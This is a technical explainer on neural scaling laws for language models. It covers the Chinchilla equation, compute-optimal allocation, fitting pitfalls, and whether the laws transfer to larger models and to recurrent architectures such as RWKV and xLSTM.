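# Do scaling laws for dense transformer language models hold for very large models and for other architectures such as RWKV?

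## What scaling laws say and what it means for one to carry over

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. For language models, researchers train many small models, measure how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve to the results. Developers then use the curve to plan a model that costs hundreds or thousands of times more, which they can usually afford to train only once. Most of the well-known curves come from dense transformers, which process earlier text with a mechanism called attention and use all their parameters for every token. A curve that fits small transformers well may not hold for much larger ones, or for networks with a different design, such as the recurrent model RWKV.

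### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss is the average cross-entropy per token on held-out text. For each token, the cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2.3 nats, a model is about as uncertain as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens, since e^2.3 is roughly 10.

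Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N (the network's adjustable weights), the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

The power-law pattern was found before large transformers existed. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better architectures lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. The translation system used LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, so power laws are not unique to transformers.

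Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to transformers, with models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a power law in N, in D and in C, as long as the other quantities did not limit performance. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and the depth and width of the network mattered little. They advised spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model, and many developers later trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter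 of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. Two careful studies had led to different advice on how to scale the same architecture, which raised the question of how far any such law could be trusted outside the runs used to fit it.

Both groups used the approximation C ≈ 6ND. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about 4N more. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for the whole run. For Chinchilla, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

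The 6ND shortcut leaves out the attention operations whose number depends on the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped them because they were a small share of the compute for their models. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all operations for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The omission grows with longer texts and narrower networks. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), where models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters process 4,096 tokens at a time, the missing operations add between 20% and 53% to the compute for a layer's other matrix products, with the largest increase in the smallest models. Because this error shrinks as models grow, it can bend a fitted curve, which makes it worse than a constant error.

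### The Chinchilla equation

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They interpret it as the entropy of natural text, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, the penalty for a network of finite size, and B/D^β, the penalty for a finite amount of training data. The coefficients A and B scale these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they fall as N and D grow.

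Their justification splits the loss into the loss of the best possible predictor (E), the extra loss of the best transformer of size N, and the extra loss from incomplete training. The same split applies to a recurrent network of size N, with the same E. But it doesn't show that the two extra losses follow power laws. Theory suggested exponents of about one half, but the fitted exponents were much lower.

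Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit changes the numbers considerably:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

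B is five times larger in the refit, but the two fits give similar predictions. At 100 billion tokens, E + B/D^β is 2.00 nats with the original values and 2.01 with the new ones. A larger B, a larger β and a different E can nearly cancel out over the range of the data, so comparing a single fitted constant between two architectures means little.

### The best split of a compute budget

For a fixed C, a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train it on. To find the best compromise, substitute D = C/(6N) into the equation:

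reducible loss = A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition for the minimum:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

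So the compute-optimal model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Substituting this N into A/N^α makes the size penalty proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the data penalty has the same exponent. Reducible loss along the compute-optimal path therefore falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β), or equivalently 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) proves the same identity for systems that learn by trial and error. The derivation applies to any architecture for which both penalties are power laws and compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data.

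Suppose, in round numbers, that α = β = 1/3, E = 1.8, A = 400 and B = 1,200. A model with 1 billion parameters takes 1.62 × 10^20 FLOPs to train on 27 billion tokens. The cube root of N is 1,000 and that of D is 3,000, so each penalty is 0.4 and the loss is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6, the lowest possible with that much compute. A model twice as large trained on half the tokens would reach only 2.62, but one eight times as large trained on an eighth of the tokens would reach 2.8. Plotting such losses against model size at constant compute gives an IsoFLOP profile, a shallow U-shaped curve whose lowest point marks the compute-optimal size.

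If the compute budget grows 64-fold, parameters and tokens each grow eightfold, each penalty halves, and the loss falls to 2.2. Another factor of 64 brings it to 2.0. Here γ is 1/6, and every halving of the reducible loss requires 64 times the compute. The invented exponents are close to published values. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that both are exactly one third, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies a γ of about 0.18.

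That refit also puts the best token-to-parameter ratio at about 20, consistent with how Chinchilla was trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for longer because it takes less compute to run.

### Attention and recurrence

Attention gives a model access to all the earlier text at every step. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A name from three pages earlier can therefore get nearly all the weight when it becomes relevant. Because the layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, the number of comparisons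 grows with the square of the text's length. The number of stored keys and values also grows with the length.

A recurrent model keeps a state, which is a fixed-size block of numbers. For each new token, it combines the old state with the new input, overwrites the old state with the result, and uses that to make its prediction. Compute per token stays the same regardless of text length, so total compute grows in proportion to length, and these models are also called linear-time models. But the state has to hold everything that might matter later, and the model cannot recover a detail once an update has overwritten it. LSTMs, RWKV, Mamba, xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet differ mainly in their rules for what to keep and what to overwrite. Hybrid models mix such layers with attention layers.

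Kaplan and colleagues saw signs of this difference in 2020. Their LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. This is consistent with the idea of a state that fills up, but LSTMs are an old design, and the result does not show that newer recurrent models have the same weakness. It does suggest that the Chinchilla equation is incomplete, because it has no term for state size or context length.

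The formula C = 6ND gives a transformer and a recurrent model of equal size the same compute per token at any text length, which leaves out the recurrent model's main advantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts operations separately for each architecture.

### Four meanings of "the law carries over"

The weakest claim is that the same form of equation fits the new architecture, with new values for every constant. That form is a constant plus penalties that fall as powers of N and D. Beck and colleagues fitted one form to both transformers and xLSTM, adding an exponent around the sum of the two penalties because it improved the fit. A decent fit is easy to get with five or six adjustable constants, and it shows only that the new architecture improves smoothly with scale, not how fast.

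A claim of equal exponents is much stronger. If α and β are the same, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of reducible loss in both architectures, and an advantage at small scale persists. Hestness and colleagues reported this pattern across the architectures they compared. Liu and Gore go further and propose that general mechanisms, such as the softmax function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, fix the exponents, while data and architecture change only the coefficients. Recurrent language models normally end in a softmax too, so part of the argument might apply to them, but Liu and Gore examined only transformers. In contrast, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports architectural changes that do make the curve steeper.

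There is little reason to expect the coefficients to carry over as well. If they did, the transformer's curve would also predict the new architecture's loss. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so they can change even when the network does not. The claim that coefficients carry over therefore makes sense only for models with the same data and tokenizer.

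The best split of compute between N and D matters most to someone planning a training run. The optimal N grows as compute raised to the power β/(α+β), which depends only on the ratio of the exponents. Its value at a given amount of compute also depends on A, B and the compute needed to process each token. If two architectures share the same exponents, their optimal model sizes therefore grow at the same rate, but their token-to-parameter ratios can differ. Beck and colleagues found that, for the same amount of compute, compute-optimal xLSTM models have more parameters than compute-optimal transformers and train on a similar number of tokens. This is possible because xLSTM uses less compute to mix information between tokens, which leaves more for a larger network.

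Two invented architectures show how these claims come apart. P is the example from above, with both exponents at 1/3. Q has the same E, exponents of 1/4, and coefficients A = 53 and B = 122. The same form of equation describes both, and both do best with about 27 tokens per parameter at every budget. Someone who checked only the form and the split would conclude that the law had carried over. Yet γ is 1/6 for P and 1/8 for Q:

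| Compute, relative to 1.62 × 10^20 FLOPs | Reducible loss of P | Reducible loss of Q | Compute needed to match the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | P needs 5.6 times as much |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.11 | Q needs 10 times as much |

Q looks far better in any affordable experiment and loses at the largest scale.

### The compute multiplier

The last column of that table shows compute multipliers, the number of times more compute one architecture needs than another to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues calculate them by using the two fitted laws to find the compute each architecture needs to reach a chosen loss, then dividing one amount by the other. A multiplier is easier to interpret than a gap in nats, since reducing loss by 0.05 nats takes little compute early on and a great deal later.

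When two architectures share E and γ, the multiplier is the same at every scale and equals the ratio of their reducible losses at equal compute, raised to the power 1/γ. With γ = 1/6, a reducible loss only 10% higher means 1.77 times the compute (1.1^6). When the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale, so a figure for it is incomplete without the loss or compute budget at which it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared LSTMs with modern transformers, all under 30 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times the compute at a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29 times at a threshold of 2.5, both after an adjustment for irreducible loss.

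### Larger models and other architectures

Extrapolation means applying a fitted law to the same architecture beyond the range of scales it was fitted to. The risk is that the curve bends. Hoffmann and colleagues took this risk with Chinchilla, whose compute budget was about 190 times the largest in their IsoFLOP experiments. They also saw signs of bending when they fitted straight lines separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs. The lines gave different projections, and the trend suggested that the optimal model size at very large budgets might be smaller than their law implied.

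Transferring a scaling law to another architecture is a separate step from extrapolating it to larger models. Researchers can test transfer without extrapolating by training both architectures over the same range, as Beck and colleagues did with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. A multiplier measured within that range may still be wrong far above it. Conversely, even if a transformer law held over another factor of a thousand in compute, that would be no evidence about RWKV.

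A forecast for a very large recurrent model requires both comparing architectures and extrapolating to larger scale, and an error too small to see in the comparison can grow in the extrapolation. Suppose two architectures have equal loss at the start of the invented example, but their exponents γ differ by 0.01. After a tenfold increase in compute, their losses differ by about 0.013 nats, which is less than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attribute to a run's random seed. After a 100,000-fold increase, the architecture whose loss falls more slowly needs twice as much compute as the other to reach the same loss.

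## How to fit a law that can be extrapolated

To fit a scaling law, researchers choose model sizes and token budgets, tune the training settings, train the models, decide what counts as a parameter, fit a curve, and test it on larger runs left out of the fit. Mistakes in the early steps are easy to miss, because a curve can closely fit the results of badly trained models. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both fitted smooth curves but gave conflicting advice.

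### The steps in order

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, carried out the whole procedure at sizes that many university groups can afford. They used seven model sizes from about 4 million to 268 million parameters, each roughly double the previous one. They trained each model on up to 32 tokens per parameter and measured its loss at eight points during training, which gave eight token budgets per size.

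The next step is to tune the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the warmup (an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero). The Chinchilla equation is meant to describe the best loss that a model of size N can reach on D tokens. A run with a poor learning rate ends above that loss, so it distorts the fit even if the run looks normal.

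After training, researchers have to decide which parameters to count in N. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token, which takes almost no computation, while the output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot. Both layers grow with the size of the vocabulary, so they hold most of the parameters in a very small model but only a small share in a large one.

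The next step is to fit the law and test it. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 34 million parameters, used the 67- and 134-million-parameter models to choose between versions of the method, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. The middle group is needed because someone who tries several versions and keeps the one that best predicts the largest runs has partly fitted the law to those runs.

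### IsoFLOP profiles

The IsoFLOP method finds the best model size separately at several compute budgets, then fits a line through the results:

1. Fix a budget C and choose a range of model sizes. Train each on D = C/(6N) tokens, so that all the runs use the same compute.
2. Plot the final loss against log N and fit a parabola.
3. Read off the lowest point, which gives the best size N* and the best loss for that budget.
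4. Repeat this for the other budgets.
5. Fit a straight line to log N* against log C. Its slope is the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which covers mixture-of-experts models, uses four budgets up to 3 × 10^19 FLOPs with 16 models at each, so its final line is fitted to only four points. No step of the method requires the model to use attention. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) applies the method both to ordinary language models and to models that produce text by gradually removing noise.

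A parabola is a good approximation because any smooth curve looks like one near its minimum. Further out, the curve is asymmetric unless α equals β, which shifts the minimum of the fitted parabola. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the shift is only about 2% for sizes between one eighth and eight times the optimum.

The method assumes very little about the shape of the loss, and the plots show whether the valleys are clear and whether the tested sizes lie on both sides of them. But the valleys are so shallow that changing the random seed can hide the effect of doubling the model size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, therefore replaced the parabola with a procedure that estimates its own error. They repeatedly added random noise of a realistic size to the measured losses, drew a curve through the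 points and located the minimum again. They then gave budgets with a well-determined minimum more weight in the final line.

An IsoFLOP analysis provides little information about models far from the optimum, such as a small model trained for a very long time. Researchers need to fit the whole loss surface to study those models.

### The direct parametric fit

The direct fit adjusts E, A, B, α and β together so that the Chinchilla equation matches all the runs as closely as possible. For each run, it takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss. A function called the Huber loss squares differences below 0.001 and grows only linearly beyond that, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit. A numerical optimiser then searches for the constants that give the lowest total Huber loss. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local minimum, the standard recipe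 runs it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers bootstrap the fit by resampling the runs with replacement and refitting the law thousands of times.

This method uses every run, predicts the loss for any combination of N and D, and estimates E, but all its results depend on the formula. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted several kinds of model to 80% of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and predicted the remaining 20%. A small neural network had roughly half the squared error of the Chinchilla equation. When they fitted a separate curve in D for each model size, β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, although the equation treats it as constant. They recommend dropping the equation. However, the held-out runs were inside the range of the data, and there is no particular reason to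 expect a flexible network to continue a trend outside that range. The exponent for the optimal model size also barely changed, from 0.51 with the equation to 0.48 with the network.

Leaving out the irreducible loss, E, does more harm. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting it from a power law for six Pythia models roughly halved the exponent and increased the squared error nearly tenfold.

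Numerical errors in the fit can also go unnoticed. The original Chinchilla fit stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber terms over their runs instead of summing them. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the resulting constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at large scale, while the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper pointed to about 20. The Chinchilla paper also gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers the data from the published figure again and gets an interval about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50. Rounding can also cause errors, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by 13%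 at 100 billion tokens.

So it is worth using both methods on the same runs. Here the contradiction between 70 and 20 tokens per parameter was a sign that one of the fits was wrong.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues that it grows as about C^0.5. For 1,000 times more compute, the first exponent gives a model 155 times larger, trained on 6.5 times as many tokens, while the second gives a model about 32 times larger, trained on about 32 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the results differed because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the learning rate decay schedule to each token budget, but two studies from 2024 found that this explains little of the difference.

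Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to parameter counting. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding parameters out of both N and C. In a transformer of fixed proportions, the embedding grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest grows as the cube of the width. The total is therefore approximately

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

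where M is the number of non-embedding parameters and the constant comes from the Chinchilla models. At M of about 10 million, the embedding accounts for half the total. In much smaller models it accounts for nearly everything, and N grows roughly as M^(1/3). The size penalty A/N^α then falls only as M^(−α/3), and the exponent for the optimal size changes from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3+β). If α and β are equal, it changes from 1/2 to 3/4.

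To check this over the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for models with between 790 parameters and 1.58 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. With embeddings excluded, the curves gave an exponent of 0.74 using the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 using the refitted ones. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

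Porian and colleagues took the experimental route, with more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They first imitated the set-up of Kaplan and colleagues, then corrected it piece by piece:

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer included in N and C | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
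| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate after warmup | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it for their use of large batches.

The original warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens. At a given budget, the best training length for smaller models was often shorter than that, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. This made small models look inefficient and pushed the exponent up. The batch size caused a similar problem. At about 524,000 tokens per update, the smallest compute-optimal runs made only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches helped, but only after Porian and colleagues also changed β2 (unrelated to the β in the scaling law), which controls how long the AdamW optimiser averages past gradients.

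All of these flaws mainly affect small models, so they tilt the fitted line. In the imitation of the original set-up, poor training made the loss too high and leaving out the output layer made the compute count too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The resulting curve of loss against compute almost coincided with the one from the fully tuned runs, so it did not reveal that the recommended model sizes were far off.

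### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues concluded that scaling laws hold for models as small as 4 million parameters, but only if the models' hyperparameters are very well chosen. Earlier surveys had called laws based on models below about 100 million parameters unreliable.

They drew hyperparameters at random from wide ranges: the learning rate, for example, could lie anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.1. In all, they tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four sizes used for fitting, and 64 at 268 million parameters. For every combination of size and token budget, they kept the best loss. They then repeated the fit with only part of the search:

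| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | too noisy for a reliable estimate |
| 64 | a clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | an accurate law |

In all four cases, the law was tested on the best results of the entire search. With the full method, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character, a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer.

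Good settings are rarer in small models than in large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At the smallest size, four random draws therefore all miss this range 72% of the time, while 64 draws almost never do. Porian and colleagues saw the same pattern. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats in their smallest runs but hardly at all in their largest.

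If the small models are tuned less well than the large ones, their losses are too high, so the fitted curve is too steep and the forecast for a larger model is too low. Lourie and colleagues give a formula for how much an error in a measured loss changes the forecast when the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With four model sizes, each double the last, and a forecast three doublings beyond the largest, a loss 1% too high at the smallest size lowers the forecast by 1.1%, and the same error at the largest size raises it by 1.6%. Errors at the two middle sizes have smaller effects.

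The figure of 256 depends on the width of the search ranges, so it is not a universal requirement. Porian and colleagues tuned a few settings on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted trends to the best values and used those trends to choose the settings for larger models. The problem still applies to any new architecture. Transformers have good default settings after years of use, but a recurrent network trained with settings borrowed from transformers might look worse than it is at small sizes, and its scaling law might look too steep.

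Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each training run takes little compute. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of training, also improved the forecasts. Choosing the best configuration separately for each token budget cut the squared error at 268 million parameters by 50%, and adding decay cut it by 98%. Porian and colleagues found that decay had little effect on the exponent for the optimal model size, but it did lower the loss, and more so at larger scales. A law fitted to runs without decay would therefore mispredict the loss of a large model trained with it.

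Even with this much tuning, the laws did not extrapolate far. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of the irreducible loss, E, varied widely. The losses of models this small are so far above E that they barely constrain it. At large enough sizes, a comparison between two architectures therefore depends almost entirely on two poor estimates of E.

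They had this problem when they compared two transformer designs that place the normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range, differently. Placing them before each block (pre-norm) gave better results than placing them after it (post-norm) over the sizes tested. With a separate E for each design, the fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually become better. With a shared E, they predicted that pre-norm would remain better. Both versions predicted the held-out 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the data could not show which was right. Sharing E is more defensible for two architectures trained on the same data, because E is supposed to be a property of the text.

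### When parameter counting matters

Lourie and colleagues also compared six ways of counting parameters, with or without the embedding, the output layer and the computation for attention. They found that all six gave reasonable laws and concluded that the choice makes little difference. This is surprising because the choice should matter a lot for their models. The output layer makes up 93% of the parameters they counted in the smallest model and 19% in the largest, so leaving it out stretches the range of sizes from 78-fold to roughly 950-fold.

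Pearce and Song, and Porian and colleagues, blame counting, but they examined the exponent for the optimal model size, whereas Lourie and colleagues examined how well each law predicted the loss of larger models. A law can predict those losses well and still get that exponent wrong. In very small models, where N grows as M^(1/3), a loss that follows A/N^α in total parameters N is also an exact power law in M, with an exponent one third as large. A fit with either count therefore predicts the same losses. The best split of compute does change, because it depends on the exponent and on how the researcher counts compute.

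Differences in tuning are a less likely explanation. Pearce and Song chose the best of four learning rates for each of their small models and still got an exponent for parameters of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they did not. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the contrast with two-layer transformers. The optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate when they counted embeddings, and the exponent for parameters was 0.74 when they did not. The exponents for parameters and tokens in that second fit add up to 1.13 instead of 1, so the fit was rough.

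A fit can compensate only up to a point for how parameters are counted. As models grow, the embedding becomes a small share of the total, and a law that looked straight under one counting rule bends. Lourie and colleagues tested up to eight times the largest fitted size, so their result does not show that the counting rule is harmless when extrapolating by a factor of 1,000.

When a scaling law is used to divide compute between model size and training data, N should reflect the operations each token needs, including those in the output layer and, for long texts, in attention. A comparison between architectures needs the same rule for counting N in both, because RWKV's fitted exponent also depends on that rule.

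### Coverage of token-to-parameter ratios

Many researchers train every model in a series with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. This is efficient for producing good models, but it makes the two penalties in the Chinchilla equation hard to tell apart. Suppose D = kN and α = β. Then

A/N^α + B/D^β = (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the runs determine only the sum A + B/k^α. In the invented example of the previous section, both exponents are 1/3, A is 400, B is 1,200 and k is 27, so the sum is 800. A = 700 and B = 300 give 800 as well. The two laws agree on every model trained with 27 tokens per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, they predict losses of 2.32 and 2.53. They also disagree completely about the best ratio, which is 27 tokens per parameter under one and 0.08 under the other.

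In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem persists when α and β are merely close, as they are in practice. They then trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text and compared two ways of choosing model and dataset sizes. In one, each model followed one of 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the other, they combined each of 10 model sizes with each of 12 dataset sizes, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied freely. They tested the fitted laws on models that were somewhat larger, or trained on more data, than those used for fitting.

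Across four types of scaling law, the grid of sizes and datasets gave better predictions than the fixed ratios in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and it reduced the typical error in the loss from 0.237 to 0.156. Yet the fixed ratios explained more of the variance in the runs used for fitting, 98.5% against 95.3% for the grid, so a close fit to those runs did not indicate a good forecast.

The 97.3% figure overstates how general the result is. The comparisons reuse the same trained models and differ mainly in the random starting points of the fit. The tokens-per-parameter ratios were also far below those in normal use. In a small trial with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equally large subsets from five public collections with 984 fully trained runs, the grid-like subsets did better 47% of the time. Neither design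 was reliable for deciding how to split compute between model size and data. For one of the text collections, the fit to fixed-ratio runs implied that the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.36. The fit to the grid implied C^0.68 and put the irreducible loss at zero. The mathematical argument is sound, but it is still unclear how much harm a narrow design does in practice with larger models.

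Kricheli and colleagues also offer a test that a researcher can apply before training anything. For a design with ratios k, it requires

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))²/100

where the variance and mean run over the ratios in the design. If a design passes, the least certain combination of A and B has a standard error at most about ten times that of the most certain one. With β = 0.28, half the runs at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400 pass, while 20 and 100 fail. Of 24 published designs, 11 pass. Hoffmann and colleagues pass easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, because an IsoFLOP design varies the ratio at every budget. Most of the failures are mild and mean that the division between A and B is uncertain, not that the whole fit is useless.

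### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even with a varied design, a fitted law can be poorly determined far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a law to each of four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data, using the standard method from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, the compute needed to reach the same loss was 14 to 146 times as high under the most pessimistic law as under the most optimistic.

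Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. But on artificial data, even two laws within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75. A disagreement that large would exceed most differences between architectures. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that divides the space of possible constants into boxes, discards every box that provably cannot contain a good fit, and reports the highest and lowest forecasts that remain. These are extremes, and the truth may well lie near the middle, so the range is not a confidence interval. It does show that a single best fit gives little indication of its own reliability.

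### A checklist for a published fit

- **Design.** Look for a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios, or IsoFLOP valleys with tested sizes on both sides of the minimum. With a single ratio, ignore the separate values of A and B.
- **Tuning.** The researchers should have tuned each size separately, with the most effort on the smallest models, and each architecture equally.
- **Schedule.** The warmup should be much shorter than the shortest run. For loss forecasts, the fitted runs and the target model should use the same kind of learning-rate decay.
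- **Counting.** N and C should follow the same rule and include the output layer.
- **Irreducible loss.** The formula should contain E, and a comparison of architectures on the same text should also report the result with a shared E.
- **Agreement.** The IsoFLOP and parametric methods should give similar optimal sizes.
- **Uncertainty.** A range for the forecast is more useful than a range for each constant. Distrust an exponent given to three decimal places on the basis of a few hundred runs.
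- **Held-out runs.** Check how much more compute the largest test run used than the largest fitted run, and whether the researchers settled on their method before they looked at it.

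## How to test a forecast on a larger model

Lourie and colleagues tested scaling laws on models eight times larger than any used for fitting. A test of that size is enough to expose a badly built law, but a developer needs to know whether the curve holds when compute grows by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The only direct test is to fit a law to small runs, record the loss it predicts for a much larger model, train that model and compare. To judge the result, a reader needs the range of the fitted runs, the target model's size and training data, the ratio of its compute to that of the largest fitted run, the forecast error, and the date the researchers fixed their forecast.

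The date matters because someone who already knows the target's loss can unintentionally make choices that reproduce it. The target also has to use the same data, tokenizer, learning-rate decay and rules for setting hyperparameters as the small runs. If any of these differ, the difference may make the forecast wrong even when the law holds, or may cancel an error in the law and make the forecast look accurate.

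### Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Llama 3

Hoffmann and colleagues forecast the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, not a loss. Their methods put that size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla at the top of the range. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which confirmed that a smaller model trained on more data was better. This could not show that 70 billion parameters was better than 40 billion, because they trained no 40-billion-parameter model. Their equation also doesn't give one clear loss to check, because for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.92 nats and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 1.97.

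According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run started, using none of the run's partial results. Researchers fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where c corresponds to E, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on internal code that they had kept out of the training data. In the published plot, GPT-4's loss lies almost exactly on the curve. This extrapolation is longer than any other described here, but OpenAI gave no figure for the error, showed compute only relative to GPT-4's, and kept the architecture secret. Outsiders therefore cannot convert the result into compute or tell whether it concerns a dense transformer.

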